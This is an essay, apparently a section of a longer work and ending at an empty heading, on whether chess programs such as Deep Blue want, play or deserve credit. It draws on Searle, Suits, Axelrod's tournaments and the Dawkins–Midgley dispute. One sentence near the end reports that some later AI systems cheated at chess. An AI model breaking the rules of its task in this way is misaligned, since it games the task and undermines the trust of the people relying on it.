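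In this argument, wanting-like behaviour means overcoming obstacles and persisting towards an outcome. One possible definition is that a thing wants an outcome if it reliably brings it about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. By this definition Deep Blue wanted to win, since it could beat almost any opponent whatever moves they tried. The definition doesn't include feelings, so it doesn't imply that Deep Blue would be disappointed to lose.

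The computer scientist Lance Fortnow rejected this approach in Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025). He argued that a computer follows simple instructions, and that although the resulting behaviour may be too complex for anyone to understand, its complexity is not evidence of desires. Nor did he accept goal-directed behaviour as evidence of independent agency. He wrote that treating such a system as an agent "substitutes metaphor for mechanism". Fortnow was criticising the book's treatment of future AI, but his argument would apply equally to Deep Blue.

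Dennett and McCarthy can agree with everything Fortnow says about instructions, because neither of them treats wants as an extra part of the machine. One reader replied to Computational Complexity that following instructions at a low level could count as agency at a higher level of description. McCarthy had pointed out that computing has many such levels. Transistors make up logical elements, logical elements make up a computer, and a programmer can ignore both. A description of the logical elements is still literal, even though they are made of transistors. "It wants to win" also differs from Wright's "angry" sunset, because saying that a program wants to win leads to predictions that can turn out false.

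McCarthy acknowledged that the cases still differ. The logical elements fully determine what the computer will do next, but descriptions of its beliefs and goals always leave something out. Anyone who needs an exact prediction should therefore follow Fortnow's advice and study the mechanism. Fortnow's further point about independent agency concerns where the aim came from, which Dennett deliberately leaves out of his definition. John Searle, who calls such talk "as-if intentionality", thinks the definition therefore misses something essential.

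### Overturning the board

A person who wants to win a game will object if the opponent overturns the board, swaps two pieces or refuses to move. An ordinary chess program doesn't react. It waits for the next move, or carries on from the position in its memory. A critic can therefore argue that the program doesn't want to win, and that good planning is possible without wanting anything. If others insist that it does want to win, the critic will reply that "wanting" in their sense can't be used to predict how the program will behave in the real world.

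The best reply is that the program's aim is confined to the game it represents. It only receives and produces moves, and it plays towards checkmate whatever the opponent does in the game. Overturning the board doesn't change the position in the program's memory, so the program has no obstacle to respond to.

Bennett's method for deciding what an animal wants gives independent support for the view that the program aims at checkmate in the game it has in memory. Suppose that a monkey's cry sends its companions up a tree. The monkey may want them to climb, or to believe that there is a leopard nearby. To find out which, an observer needs cases in which the cry would produce that belief without making them climb. Overturning the chessboard similarly separates two aims the program might have. If it wanted to beat the person opposite, one would expect it to protest, but it does nothing, as one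 would expect if it wants to reach checkmate in the game in memory.

Anyone who gives this reply has to concede to the critic that an aim confined to a represented game gives no reason to expect the program to defend the board, the power supply or anything else outside the game. Deep Blue is therefore poor evidence about the systems that worry Yudkowsky and Soares, which can act more widely.

Bennett's method also lets us describe the program's aim more exactly than "the program wanted the open file". A program that uses Shannon's formula scores the file only by the legal moves it adds. If moving the rook to the file would add five legal moves and moving a bishop would add six, the program would move the bishop, other things being equal. The club player was right to ascribe an aim to the program, but "it wanted more freedom for its pieces" describes that aim better.

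## The argument that a chess program does not really play

Some philosophers argue that a program can aim at checkmate without playing chess. Some of them say that the moves mean nothing to the program, others that it has not taken on the rules as a player does, and others that it is only an instrument that people use to play. These reasons need to be tested separately, because a person can hold one without the others. For example, someone who is convinced that Deep Blue thought about its moves may still call it a tool.

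### Whether the moves mean anything to the program

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined himself in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He follows the rules and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, but he understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks in the room, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

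People often say that machines know things. Searle's examples are a door that "knows when to open" because of its photoelectric cell, and an adding machine that knows how to add but not how to divide. He thought people talk this way because they make tools for their own purposes and readily apply the language of purposes to the tools. But in his view "nothing is proved by such attributions", and the adding machine has no understanding at all, not even the partial kind he has of German. This is a good answer to anyone who argues that programs understand chess because people say they do. It doesn't show that programs fail to understand chess, and for that Searle relies on his Chinese room argument.

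Searle distinguishes intrinsic, derived and as-if intentionality, as Jafarov (2019) sets out his account. Kasparov's belief that his queen is under attack has intrinsic intentionality, because it is about the queen regardless of how anyone else interprets it. The sentence "the queen is under attack" in a newspaper has derived intentionality, because it gets its meaning from the people who use the words. Searle doesn't count as-if intentionality as real intentionality. In a passage that Murphy (2014) quotes, he says that his carburettor "knows when to enrich the mixture", but he doesn't think it knows anything.

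The distinction separates two things people say about chess programs. A pattern in the program's memory stands for a queen on d5 because programmers gave it that use, so "the program has the queen on d5" can be true in the derived sense. "The program wants the bishop" is harder to explain this way. SIUE's *Searle*, a set of course notes, allows such a program at most an intentionality that depends on its programmers'. The programmers wanted the program to win, but they had probably never seen the position, so it is hard to see how a desire for that bishop could derive from theirs.

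Searle applied his argument to Deep Blue in *I Married a Computer*, his 1999 review of a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil in The New York Review of Books. He wrote that Kasparov was looking at the board, working out his next move and planning his strategy, and so "was, quite literally, playing chess". Searle argued that nothing remotely like this happened inside Deep Blue, which shuffled symbols that might as well have stood for baseball plays or dance steps. He then adapted his Chinese room thought experiment to chess. A man who has never learned the game receives symbols, looks up in a book what to do, and passes other symbols back. If the book is good enough, he wins, and the people outside wrongly conclude that he understands chess.

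The general argument has three premises:

1. A program is purely formal, meaning that it specifies operations on symbols without regard to what they mean.
2. Minds have contents, meaning that thoughts are about things.
3. Formal operations on symbols are not enough, by themselves, to give the symbols meaning.

It follows that running a program is not enough to have a mind. To conclude that Deep Blue wasn't playing, Searle also has to assume that the machine had nothing relevant besides its program, and that playing chess requires understanding it.

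Functionalists reject premise 3. They define a mental state by its causes and effects. The belief that one's queen is under attack, for instance, is the state that is caused by attacks on the queen and leads a player to move or defend her. On this view, if a state of a sufficiently sophisticated program has all of those causes and effects, it is a belief about the queen.

Kurzweil made a related argument in a letter to The New York Review of Books. He wrote that the man in the room is only the central processing unit and that the understanding belongs to the whole system, just as Kurzweil understands English although none of his neurons does. Searle had answered this argument in 1980 by letting the man memorize the rules and do all the work in his head. The system is then inside him, and he still understands nothing. But Searle's answer assumes that a person must understand whatever a system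 inside him understands, which Kurzweil's side denies. In 1999 Searle answered that if the man cannot get from the symbols to their meaning, neither can the whole computer. This answer repeats premise 3, so the room illustrates the premise but doesn't prove it.

The picture of a man with a book also makes the system look small. At one position a second, he would need more than six years to examine as many positions as Deep Blue did in one second. When Kurzweil made a similar complaint, Searle replied that the argument doesn't require anyone to carry out the steps. That is correct, but the difference in scale is still a reason to be wary of how obvious the conclusion feels.

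Premise 3 is less obvious for chess than for Chinese. The Chinese word for a hamburger refers to hamburgers, which are outside the room. But van Gelder pointed out that nothing outside the board matters to chess. A rook is whatever starts in the corner and moves in straight lines, and blindfold players do without physical pieces. Someone who worked through a chess program by hand would be dealing with everything that makes a rook a rook. According to *Jon Searle I Married a Computer* (2002), a rebuttal of the review, he would come to recognize patterns and remember results, and might become quite good. It is unclear when he would really be playing. Searle could answer that the man is learning, which the program need not do.

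Searle's remark about dance steps has the same weakness. If a dance had exactly the same positions, permitted steps and outcomes as chess, it would arguably be chess with dancers as pieces.

Searle also distinguishes features of the world that don't depend on observers, such as mass, from those that do, such as money. He puts football games in the second group, and chess games presumably belong there too. But a dollar bill really is money, even though only people's attitudes make it so. Likewise, if the match rules count Deep Blue's output as a move, it is a move, whatever went on inside the machine. Searle needs a separate argument that whoever makes the moves must understand them, and his description of Kasparov shows only that one player did.

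### Whether the program takes on the rules

The philosopher Bernard Suits offered such a reason in *The Grasshopper* (1978), though he was writing about games, not computers. Reiland's *Squid Games and the Lusory Attitude* sets out Suits's definition. To play a game is to try to bring about a specific state of affairs using only means that the rules permit. The rules must forbid more efficient means in favour of less efficient ones, and the player must accept the rules "just because they make possible such activity". Suits called this acceptance the lusory attitude. The easiest way to get a ball into a hole is to carry it there, but a golfer hits it with a club because otherwise there would be no golf. Similarly, a chess player could trap the enemy king much sooner by making several moves in a row, but would then not be playing chess.

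If aiming for checkmate counts as trying, the program meets the first parts of the definition. It has more trouble with the lusory attitude, because a program that lists only legal moves never has the option of moving three times in a row, so it doesn't give that up for the sake of the game. In *Reflections in a Chessboard*, John C. Wright similarly argues that Deep Blue doesn't understand what rules are or why games have them. He says that if you asked it to adopt a house rule against capturing *en passant*, a way of taking a pawn that has just advanced two squares, you would get no answer.

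Suits's condition might seem to exclude some people as well, such as a grandmaster who is sick of chess and plays only to pay the rent. The philosopher Thomas Hurka, whom Reiland discusses, distinguishes three readings of the condition. The weakest requires players to accept the rules just so that they can engage in the activity. The middle reading requires them to want to engage in it for its own sake, and the strongest requires them to want the challenge that the rules create as well. The grandmaster fails the two stronger readings but meets the weakest, because he has to play chess to earn his fee. Hurka and Reiland both prefer the weakest reading. *Grasshopper Theology* likewise describes the lusory attitude as something players must have "among any other reasons" for taking part.

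Suits would add that the grandmaster is playing a game but is not at play, because he is working. If he and his opponent merely shuffle their pieces until they can agree a draw, Suits would call them triflers, who take part in the institution of chess without playing it.

A small child is a harder case, because a five-year-old who has never heard of *en passant* can't accept that rule for any reason, and she may be at the board only because her father insists. Reiland uses the example of the television series Squid Game, in which organisers make debtors play children's games and shoot the losers. The debtors accept the rules to stay alive, but they are certainly playing. Reiland concludes that players need not accept the rules themselves, as long as somebody has put the rules in force for them in order to make the game possible. On this view, people can also play without fully understanding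 the rules, provided that the officials understand them.

Reiland writes only about people, but the revision helps the program, because the match organisers can put the rules in force for it. One objection is that a computer has no rules to follow, since it cannot do otherwise than it does. Someone playing against a computer raised this in the AskPhilosophers question *I was just playing chess against my computer, and suddenly I realized*, suggesting that computer chess has only "laws of nature". The philosopher Alexander George replied that human bodies and brains obey laws of nature too, and asked whether human players are really conscious of following rules, "or do they just act?" Tournament practice supports him, since an arbiter can enforce the rules against a program that runs out of time or makes an illegal move because of a bug.

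The American philosopher John Haugeland requires more of a player than Suits or Reiland does. His essay *Truth and Rule-Following*, in the collection *Having Thought*, distinguishes two sorts of skill, which *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* illustrates with chess. Mundane skills include recognizing a bishop and moving it along a diagonal. Constitutive skills are the ability to tell whether what happens on the board meets the standards that make it chess.

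Suppose White's only bishop began on a light square and is now on a dark one. A player may have seen it correctly both times, but only someone who knows that a bishop always stays on squares of one colour can tell that something has gone wrong. Haugeland adds that players must also be committed to the standards, which means refusing to tolerate a breach. They find out what went wrong and correct it, or they give up the game.

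The bored grandmaster meets this condition, since he would stop the clock and call the arbiter. The child partly meets it, since she may overlook the bishop but will probably protest if her father moves twice. An ordinary program also partly meets it, because it can detect and reject illegal moves. But if the operator sets up a position with the bishop on the wrong square, the program may simply search from that position.

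A programmer could easily make the program compare each position with the record of the game, call the arbiter when they differ, and resign if nobody corrects the mistake. Few people who deny that programs play would change their minds. They would say that the program still doesn't care whether the game is a proper one, but then they are testing for something other than what a player does when the rules are broken.

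Hauser, in *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?*, finds the same difficulty with attempts to deny that his calculator calculates. Standards such as autonomy and self-consciousness are either so strict that people fail them too, or impossible to verify in anyone but oneself. This is a serious problem for the chess argument if caring has to be a private feeling, but less serious if caring shows in what people do away from the board, as when the child sulks for an hour because her father cheated.

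### Whether people play and the program is their tool

In *What's Wrong With HAL?*, an artificial intelligence workshop paper from the year of Deep Blue's victory, Ford and Hayes (1997) suggested describing Kasparov's opponent as a human being who used Deep Blue to help him choose his moves. They found it remarkable that this man did so well "when he knows so little chess". They compared Deep Blue to a steam shovel and a scientific calculator. It had no agenda of its own and only worked out a good move from a position. Searle similarly thought that the real competition was between Kasparov and a team of engineers and programmers.

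In his version of the argument, Wright compares Deep Blue to a written will. A dying man may say aloud who should have his property or write it down for people to read later. The words are his either way, and the paper only conveys them. Wright thinks Deep Blue likewise passes on the intelligence of the people who made it.

The usual reply is that the comparison with a will fails because none of Deep Blue's makers could have found its moves. The dying man knew what he wanted to say before he wrote his will, but nobody at IBM had most of the moves in mind until they appeared. According to van Gelder, the team included an international grandmaster, but there would have been little need for the machine if he could have found such moves at the board.

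This reply does not defeat the comparison with a steam shovel, because Ford and Hayes begin by admitting that the man knows little chess. People make tools to do what they can't do unaided. Nobody could dig so large a trench by hand, but we still say that the driver dug it. The important difference is that the driver decides where the bucket goes, while the man who sat opposite Kasparov and moved the pieces for Deep Blue didn't choose the moves. A player who weighs a program's suggestions and chooses among them is using a tool to play chess, but if he copies every move, he leaves all the choosing to the program, and his opponent might well complain of having played the program instead of him.

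That complaint shows that the person using the tool isn't always the player, but it doesn't show that the program is. Being a tool doesn't prevent a thing from playing, though. Ford and Hayes themselves say that tools of this kind "really do think", and they imagine a dog that is the second-best chess player in the world. If its owner entered it in tournaments for the prize money, he would be using the dog even though it was the one playing. "IBM used Deep Blue to beat Kasparov" and "Deep Blue played Kasparov" can likewise both be true.

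Someone might object that the dog is different because nobody designed it. *humans can't play chess* (1994), by a programmer whose chess program learned from experience, parodies this idea. Evolution has designed some clever learning algorithms, the programmer writes, which sometimes get good results through study and practice, but this "reflects nothing on human achievement". The parody works against the view that a player's ability must not come from outside, since Kasparov had teachers and didn't design his own brain. The parody doesn't answer Wright's other complaint, that the program has no idea it is in a game.

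### Aeroplanes, submarines and holidays

Some writers think all these arguments take the word "play" too seriously. McDermott's comparison with an aeroplane that doesn't flap its wings was about thinking, but it is an equally good answer to anyone who says that Deep Blue didn't play because its methods differed from Kasparov's.

McDermott also argued that a full explanation of Kasparov's skill would make it look just as "blind". Suppose a grandmaster's insight comes from comparing the position with 10,000 others he has studied. He isn't aware of the comparisons, so the right position seems simply to occur to him. If a computer did the same, we would see it laboriously checking all 10,000 and be less impressed.

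In a remark reproduced on Quotewise, the linguist Noam Chomsky said that asking whether a computer is playing chess is like asking whether aeroplanes can fly or robots can murder. He called these "questions of decision, not fact", where the decision is whether to extend a word metaphorically. In another remark on Quotewise, he said that robots will think if you call what submarines do swimming. English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but usually don't say that submarines swim, and an engineer who knew everything about both machines would have no reason to call either usage a mistake.

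McDermott and Chomsky are often cited together, but their points conflict. If McDermott's comparison of Deep Blue to an aeroplane holds, then the program really does play and Searle is wrong. On Chomsky's view, there is no fact about whether it plays, so Searle can't be wrong about that.

*Can Machines Think?*, an early reply to Turing in the journal *Philosophy*, gives a reason to doubt that whether machines think is only a question about words. It says that if the question were merely how people would be using English in the year 2000, there would be no problem, and nobody would feel "surprised and a little hurt" by the suggestion that machines think. Hurt feelings are weak evidence, since people can be upset by a confusion, but they suggest that many people take the question to be about something besides usage.

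The comparison with aeroplanes works because "fly" describes what happens. Anything that travels through the air under its own power flies, whatever its mechanism. Other verbs describe more than what happens. An airliner that takes tourists to Majorca and brings them home makes the same journey as they do, but only the tourists have been on holiday. People go on holiday for rest or pleasure, and the trip has no such point for the airliner. That, rather than its mechanism, is why the airliner has not been on holiday. We could decide to say that airliners take holidays, but this would not give them any rest or pleasure.

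McDermott and Chomsky leave open whether "play chess" is more like "fly" or "go on holiday". The bored grandmaster and the debtors in Squid Game show that a player need not enjoy the game or have chosen it freely, which makes "play chess" more like "fly". But each player still has a reason to play. The grandmaster wants his fee, the debtors want to live, and the child may want to please her father. A program's aim of checkmate explains why the program makes one move instead of another, but it is not a reason of this kind because it does not explain why the program plays at all.

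People use "play" in two senses. In one, playing chess means making the moves. Deep Blue played the rook to d1, and in this sense it played chess and played it well. In the other, playing also requires having one's own reasons to play. Deep Blue did not play in this sense, because the only reasons for its playing chess were IBM's.

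## Moral words given a technical meaning: nice strategies and selfish genes

Much of the dispute over whether Deep Blue played chess is about what "play" already means. A writer can avoid such a dispute by explicitly giving a word a new meaning. The political scientist Robert Axelrod did this when he called certain computer programs "nice", as did the biologist Richard Dawkins when he called genes "selfish". Both chose familiar moral words, so their work is a good test of how much a definition can achieve.

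### Axelrod's tournaments

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to "cooperate" or "defect" without knowing what the other will do. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1984) gives each player 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. But if both defect, they get 1 point each when they could have had 3 by cooperating.

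If the same players meet repeatedly, each can respond to the other's earlier moves. To find out how to do well in this repeated game, Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for a tournament, "much like a computer chess tournament". Each of the 14 entries played all the others and a program that chose at random. A second tournament had 62 entries from six countries. Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto won both with Tit for Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move.

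Axelrod credited Tit for Tat's success to its being "nice, retaliatory, forgiving and clear", a verdict that the game theorist Ken Binmore quotes and disputes in his review of Axelrod's later book, *The Complexity of Cooperation*. A nice program is never the first to defect. A retaliatory program answers a defection with a defection, and a forgiving one can go back to cooperating afterwards. ("Clear", which is not a moral word, means that an opponent can easily work out what the program is doing.)

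A program can be nice and retaliatory without being forgiving. One called Grim cooperates until its opponent defects, then defects for the rest of the match. If the opponent defects only in round 3, Tit for Tat defects in round 4 and then cooperates again, but Grim defects from round 4 on.

Suppose Tit for Tat plays ten rounds against Always Defect, a program that defects in every round. In the first round Tit for Tat gets 0 and Always Defect gets 5. Both defect in the other nine rounds and get 1 point each time, so Always Defect wins by 14 to 9. Two copies of Tit for Tat cooperate throughout and score 30 each. If two Tit for Tats and one Always Defect all play each other, each Tit for Tat totals 39 points and Always Defect totals 28.

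| Program | Points against Tit for Tat | Points against Always Defect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Tit for Tat | 30 | 9 | 39 |
| Second Tit for Tat | 30 | 9 | 39 |
| Always Defect | 14 + 14 | no match | 28 |

Always Defect wins both its matches but finishes with the lowest total score. Tit for Tat can never outscore its opponent in a match, because it defects only after the opponent has defected, but it can still finish with the highest total.

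The result depends on which programs take part. With one Tit for Tat and two Always Defects, Tit for Tat scores 9 + 9 = 18, while each Always Defect scores 14 + 10 = 24. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the entries' surviving code working again and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for Tat won about 63 per cent of the runs, and a program by Otto Borufsen won about 31 per cent. They also found that the original field of entries was especially favourable to Tit for Tat.

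### Taking the moral words out

Axelrod's account is full of moral words. Besides "nice" and "forgiving", he uses "cooperate" and "defect", and he calls the 5-point payoff the "temptation" and the 0-point payoff the "sucker's payoff". The programs themselves represent these moves as numbers. In the code that Knight and colleagues recovered, 0 stands for cooperating and 1 for defecting. J stands for the opponent's previous move, and Tit for Tat only returns J.

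We can rewrite Axelrod's explanation in the same way. A nice program plays 1 only if its opponent has played 1 in an earlier round. Axelrod says that niceness keeps Tit for Tat out of "unnecessary trouble", meaning that two nice programs always play 0 and get 3 points each per round. He says that retaliation discourages the other side from persisting, meaning that an opponent that keeps playing 1 gets 5 points once and then 1 point per round. Forgiveness restores cooperation, meaning that if the opponent goes back to playing 0, Tit for Tat plays 0 in the next round and both can get 3 points again. The new version is harder to remember, but it predicts the same moves and scores.

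People can also disagree about nice programs without using the moral words or deciding whether any program is unkind. Binmore argues that evolution will not reliably favour nice programs, and describes a rival called Tat for Tit, which starts by defecting and switches its choice whenever its opponent defects. Two copies of it get 1 point each in the first round and 3 in each of the next nine, so each scores 28 over ten rounds, 2 points fewer than each of two Tit for Tats would. Against a program that always cooperates, Tat for Tit defects every time and scores 50, while Tit for Tat would score 30. In simulations by Probst that Binmore cites, "mean" programs of this type eventually take over. Whether they would do so elsewhere depends on the scores and on which new programs keep arriving.

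Other researchers have called the same rule "Simpleton" and "Pavlov". Binmore thinks the name "Simpleton" is prejudicial, and it might well lead a reader to expect the program to lose.

### Jealous atoms and altruistic oak trees

In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), Dawkins argued that the best way to understand evolution is to ask which genes are copied at the expense of their rivals. The philosopher Mary Midgley attacked the book in *Gene-juggling* (1979), published in the journal *Philosophy*. She wrote that genes can no more be selfish than atoms can be jealous or biscuits teleological. She accepted metaphors in science if scientists first dropped the implications that don't apply, as biologists who speak of a "mechanism" have dropped the implication that somebody made it. Anyone who speaks of a "selfish gene" must likewise drop the implication of a conscious motive. She thought Dawkins kept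 it because he needed it to get from "genes are selfish" to "people are selfish".

Dawkins (1981) replied in the same journal with *In Defence of Selfish Genes*, which repeated the definition from his book. An entity is altruistic if its behaviour increases another such entity's welfare at the expense of its own, and selfish if its behaviour has the opposite effect. "Welfare" means chances of survival. Dawkins said that because the definition concerns only effects, biologists who use these words are not talking about feelings, even metaphorically.

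Dawkins's example was an oak tree that grows fewer leaves than would be best for it and so casts less shade on the saplings nearby. The tree has no emotions and calculates nothing, but it is altruistic by this definition. A biologist can then work out when natural selection would favour such a tree, for instance when the saplings are its close relatives. Dawkins asked why Midgley had not also told physicists that particles cannot have "charm", their name for a property of certain particles. He wrote that a philosopher may dislike a definition but cannot reasonably substitute her own and then call the result nonsense.

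Jeremy Stangroom, in *Misunderstanding Richard Dawkins*, adds that Midgley confused genes with the animals that carry them. A selfish gene can produce an altruistic animal. Dawkins's example is a gene that makes mothers care for their young. Copies of it tend to survive in the young, so by his definition the gene is selfish, although the mother is altruistic.

In *Selfish Genes and Social Darwinism* (1983), Midgley apologized for her earlier tone but kept her main objections. She granted that scientists may redefine words, but denied that every redefinition is a good one. She said that "selfish" is mainly about motive, so a definition that leaves motive out abandons the word's normal meaning. She asked why biologists did not say "self-replicating" or "competitive" instead.

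### Whether the definition makes the sentence true

On Dawkins's definition, "this oak is altruistic" can be true, though it is false if the tree grows as many leaves as is best for it. "Tit for Tat is nice" is also true on its technical definition, and anyone can check it by reading the code. Midgley's remark about jealous atoms therefore doesn't answer what Dawkins said about genes. It shows that genes are not selfish in the ordinary sense, which he had told readers he was not using.

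Dawkins went further when he defended his statement that we are "robot vehicles blindly programmed to preserve the selfish molecules known as genes". He called this "the literal truth", provided that certain key words have the meanings biologists give them. The statement might be true on those terms, but calling it "literal" is misleading because the words no longer have their ordinary meanings.

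Midgley also pointed out that Dawkins had defined "gene" and "selfish" but had not discussed "machine", "vehicle" or "blindly programmed". Defining the first two terms does not change the meaning of the others. Dawkins compared bodies to computers programmed to win at chess, but people wrote the chess programs and nobody wrote the genes, so "programmed" needs a new meaning as well.

Technical definitions may also leave little to be settled by evidence. Dawkins defined a gene as any piece of chromosome that might last long enough to serve as a unit of natural selection. In a passage that Midgley quotes, he admitted to defining it so that "I cannot help being right" about genes being the basic unit of selection. She called the result a tautology. He replied that he wanted a practical unit, and that biologists have no sharper one. His reply is a reasonable defence of the definition, but a claim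 that is true largely by definition cannot tell us much about how people behave.

### When the old meaning comes back

We can check an author's conclusion by replacing each redefined word with its definition and seeing whether the conclusion still follows. The first chapter of *The Selfish Gene* includes the advice "Let us try to teach generosity and altruism, because we are born selfish". If we substitute the definition, "we are born selfish" means that people are born to behave in ways that improve their own chances of survival at the expense of others. That doesn't follow from the selfishness of genes, because selfish genes can produce an altruistic mother.

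If "selfish" has its ordinary meaning here, Dawkins is saying that people are naturally selfish in their motives. But in 1981 he wrote that he doubted whether human emotional nature is fundamentally selfish, and that even if genes had selfish feelings, it would not follow that people do. So the sentence either does not follow from his theory or is a claim he doubted. He did not discuss it in his reply to Midgley. He defended a different passage, which compares successful genes to Chicago gangsters, and he was right that she had misread that comparison as being about people rather than genes.

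Midgley found a clearer case near the end of the book, where Dawkins discusses cultivating "pure, disinterested altruism" and says that it "has no place in nature". Yet by his own definition, nature contains a great deal of altruism. For example, he describes large fish that let smaller fish clean inside their mouths and then swim away uneaten, which he calls "a considerable feat of altruism". The altruism that has no place in nature must therefore be a matter of motive, which his definition excludes.

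Stangroom defends Dawkins on the grounds that he explicitly denied advocating a morality based on evolution. This answers anyone who thinks Dawkins recommended selfishness, but not Midgley, whose complaint is about Dawkins's description of what people are like.

Some of Dawkins's advice still makes sense in literal language. He hoped that people who understood their selfish genes might be able to "upset their designs". This means that if we learn how our genes influence our behaviour, we may be able to resist that influence. Midgley thought that giving such advice to mere gene-machines would be as futile as "inviting a chess-machine to play leap-frog", but she was objecting to the word "machine", which Dawkins had not defined.

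Axelrod also gave advice to people. *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) presents the first tournament as a "primer" on how to play the game effectively. His 1984 book begins by asking when a person should cooperate and when a person should be selfish, and applies the question to friends, businesses and US dealings with the Soviet Union. In a passage that Quotewise reproduces, he suggests that players who want to do well in a long series of prisoner's dilemmas should avoid envy, never defect first, answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, and not try to be too clever.

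The advice never to defect first is advice to be "nice" in the technical sense, with the definition in place of the word. "Don't be envious" means here that a player should not try to outscore the opponent, though it sounds like moral advice. A player who feels bitterly envious could still follow it. The example with three programs supports this advice, since Tit for Tat lost to Always Defect by 14 to 9 and still finished with more points overall.

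Cooperation in Axelrod's sense need not be morally good. In one of his examples, a company with only one major competitor may keep its prices high, expecting the competitor to do the same, which benefits both companies "at the expense of the consumer". Axelrod counts this as cooperation, and by his definition a company that is never the first to cut its prices is nice.

Axelrod's four suggestions therefore don't depend on the ordinary meanings of the moral words. They could still be bad advice for someone whose situation is unlike the game. The tournaments matched programs in pairs, so only the other program in the pair could punish a defection. Binmore points out that in a larger group somebody else may do the punishing. His objection is to the model, so redefining the words would not answer it.

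Readers may take a technical term in its everyday sense even when the author is careful. Binmore says a journalist told him that Tit for Tat was a scientific fact because badgers apparently divide the time they spend grooming each other very equally. In everyday English, "tit for tat" suggests fairness, but the program only copies its opponent's last move and has no standard of fairness.

### Choosing a word to redefine

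Midgley's first rule for redefining a word was that the new meaning should be part of the ordinary one. Shannon's "mobility" satisfies it, because having many legal moves is one way of being mobile. But the rule is too strict, since "charm" in physics has nothing to do with ordinary charm and doesn't mislead anyone. Midgley accepted the physicists' use because nobody could read their sentences in the ordinary sense. But many of Dawkins's sentences about selfishness make familiar sense with the ordinary meaning, and she thought readers would still take them that way even if the definition was repeated from time to time.

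A better rule, then, is to avoid redefining a word if readers could easily believe the same sentences in the old sense. Dawkins came close to this rule. He wrote that if he spoke of a "selfish elephant", he would have to keep saying which sense he meant, because elephants may well have feelings like our own selfishness. He thought he was safe with genes, which obviously have no feelings. But that reasoning doesn't cover his statement that "we are born selfish", because people can certainly be selfish in the ordinary sense.

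A newly invented word would avoid the problem, but readers would have to learn it, and few would remember a book with such a word in its title. Redefining a familiar word also has an advantage over using it as a loose metaphor, because critics can substitute the definition into each sentence and see what follows. Midgley's objection to "no place in nature" is strong because Dawkins had defined altruism precisely.

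Dawkins suggested that some of Midgley's objections were pedantic. When physicists imagine a train travelling at nearly the speed of light, he wrote, "only a pedant" would point out that trains can't go that fast. Nobody will form a false belief about railways from this example. Telling a biologist that selfish genes have no motives would be pedantic too, since she won't be misled either. But the same remark could help a general reader who is about to conclude from *The Selfish Gene* that human kindness is a sham.

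A programmer could likewise call a chess program "generous" if it accepts every draw it is offered while ahead. An opponent can check whether it does by offering it draws. If he concludes that he owes it thanks for accepting one, he has gone back to the ordinary meaning of "generous", because a program can follow the rule without any concern for him.

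## Whether a chess program can deserve credit or blame

An opponent may have to admit that a program outplayed him, even though he has no reason to thank it for accepting a draw. Dennett (2020), in *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, an essay he drafted soon after the 1996 match between Deep Blue and Kasparov, argued that Deep Blue deserved the credit for winning the first game, though Kasparov went on to win the match. (HAL is the computer that kills astronauts in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.) Dennett gave Deep Blue the credit because the program, not its designers, found the winning moves. While Kasparov was attacking its king, it calculated that it had time to take a distant pawn. Dennett thought that Murray Campbell, one of the designers, would never have dared to consider this. He wrote that people may congratulate the designers too, but in the same spirit they might congratulate Kasparov's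 teachers and parents.

Dennett did not think Deep Blue could deserve blame. Cheating was "literally unthinkable" to it, he wrote, and a player that can only play chess has no other way to do wrong. But if Deep Blue was responsible enough to deserve credit, it is not obvious why it could never deserve blame.

### Credit for the moves and credit for the player

"Credit" and "blame" both have a causal sense. A storm can be to blame for a fallen tree, although nobody thinks the storm behaved badly. In this sense, Deep Blue deserves credit for its good moves because they came from Deep Blue and not from Campbell. It is equally to blame for its bad moves, including those that lost it the match.

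Moral blame is a judgment on whoever acted. In *Moral Luck*, an essay in the collection *Free Will*, edited by Gary Watson (1982), the philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote that when we blame someone we are judging him, not merely saying that it is bad that he acted as he did or bad that he exists. Moral credit is the same kind of judgment, as when we admire a player for his honesty or courage.

Dennett's argument about who found the moves shows only that Deep Blue deserves causal credit, not credit for courage. Campbell would have needed courage to capture the distant pawn, but the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan, whom Dennett quotes, said of Deep Blue that "the machine has no fear". If so, the capture was a good move but not a brave one. Deep Blue can also get credit for skill, since it played well by the standards of chess, but this is no more a moral judgment than calling Alfred a good tennis player.

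The puzzle therefore comes from comparing causal credit with moral blame. Deep Blue can have both causal credit and causal blame, but there is so far no reason to give it moral credit or moral blame. Consistent with this, Dennett called Deep Blue the best candidate for the role of Kasparov's "responsible opponent", but added that this was not enough for full moral responsibility.

### Whether anyone can do wrong by playing chess

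Dennett's claim that chess offers no misdeed except cheating is too strong, as his own examples show. He imagined a grandmaster who secretly throws a game to save a life or keep a promise, and said we might blame a player who failed to. Suppose a gambler will have a hostage shot if White wins. If the grandmaster playing White knows this and still gives checkmate for the prize money, he does something terrible, although the move is legal and he has not cheated.

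If Deep Blue played the same move, it would not deserve blame, because it has no information about the hostage and no way of receiving any. This explanation is better than Dennett's because it depends on what Deep Blue can take into account, not on what chess players can do. Dennett's 1996 draft of *Did HAL Commit Murder?* claimed more cautiously that there were "no ready examples" of cases in which we might want to blame a chess computer. His remark about cheating also does not apply to every program. Deep Blue considered only legal moves, but researchers have reported that some later systems cheated at chess.

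A grandmaster who had never heard of the hostage would not deserve blame either. But we could blame him for this if he had known, and we could blame him for other things. Deep Blue seems exempt from blame more generally.

### Resentment

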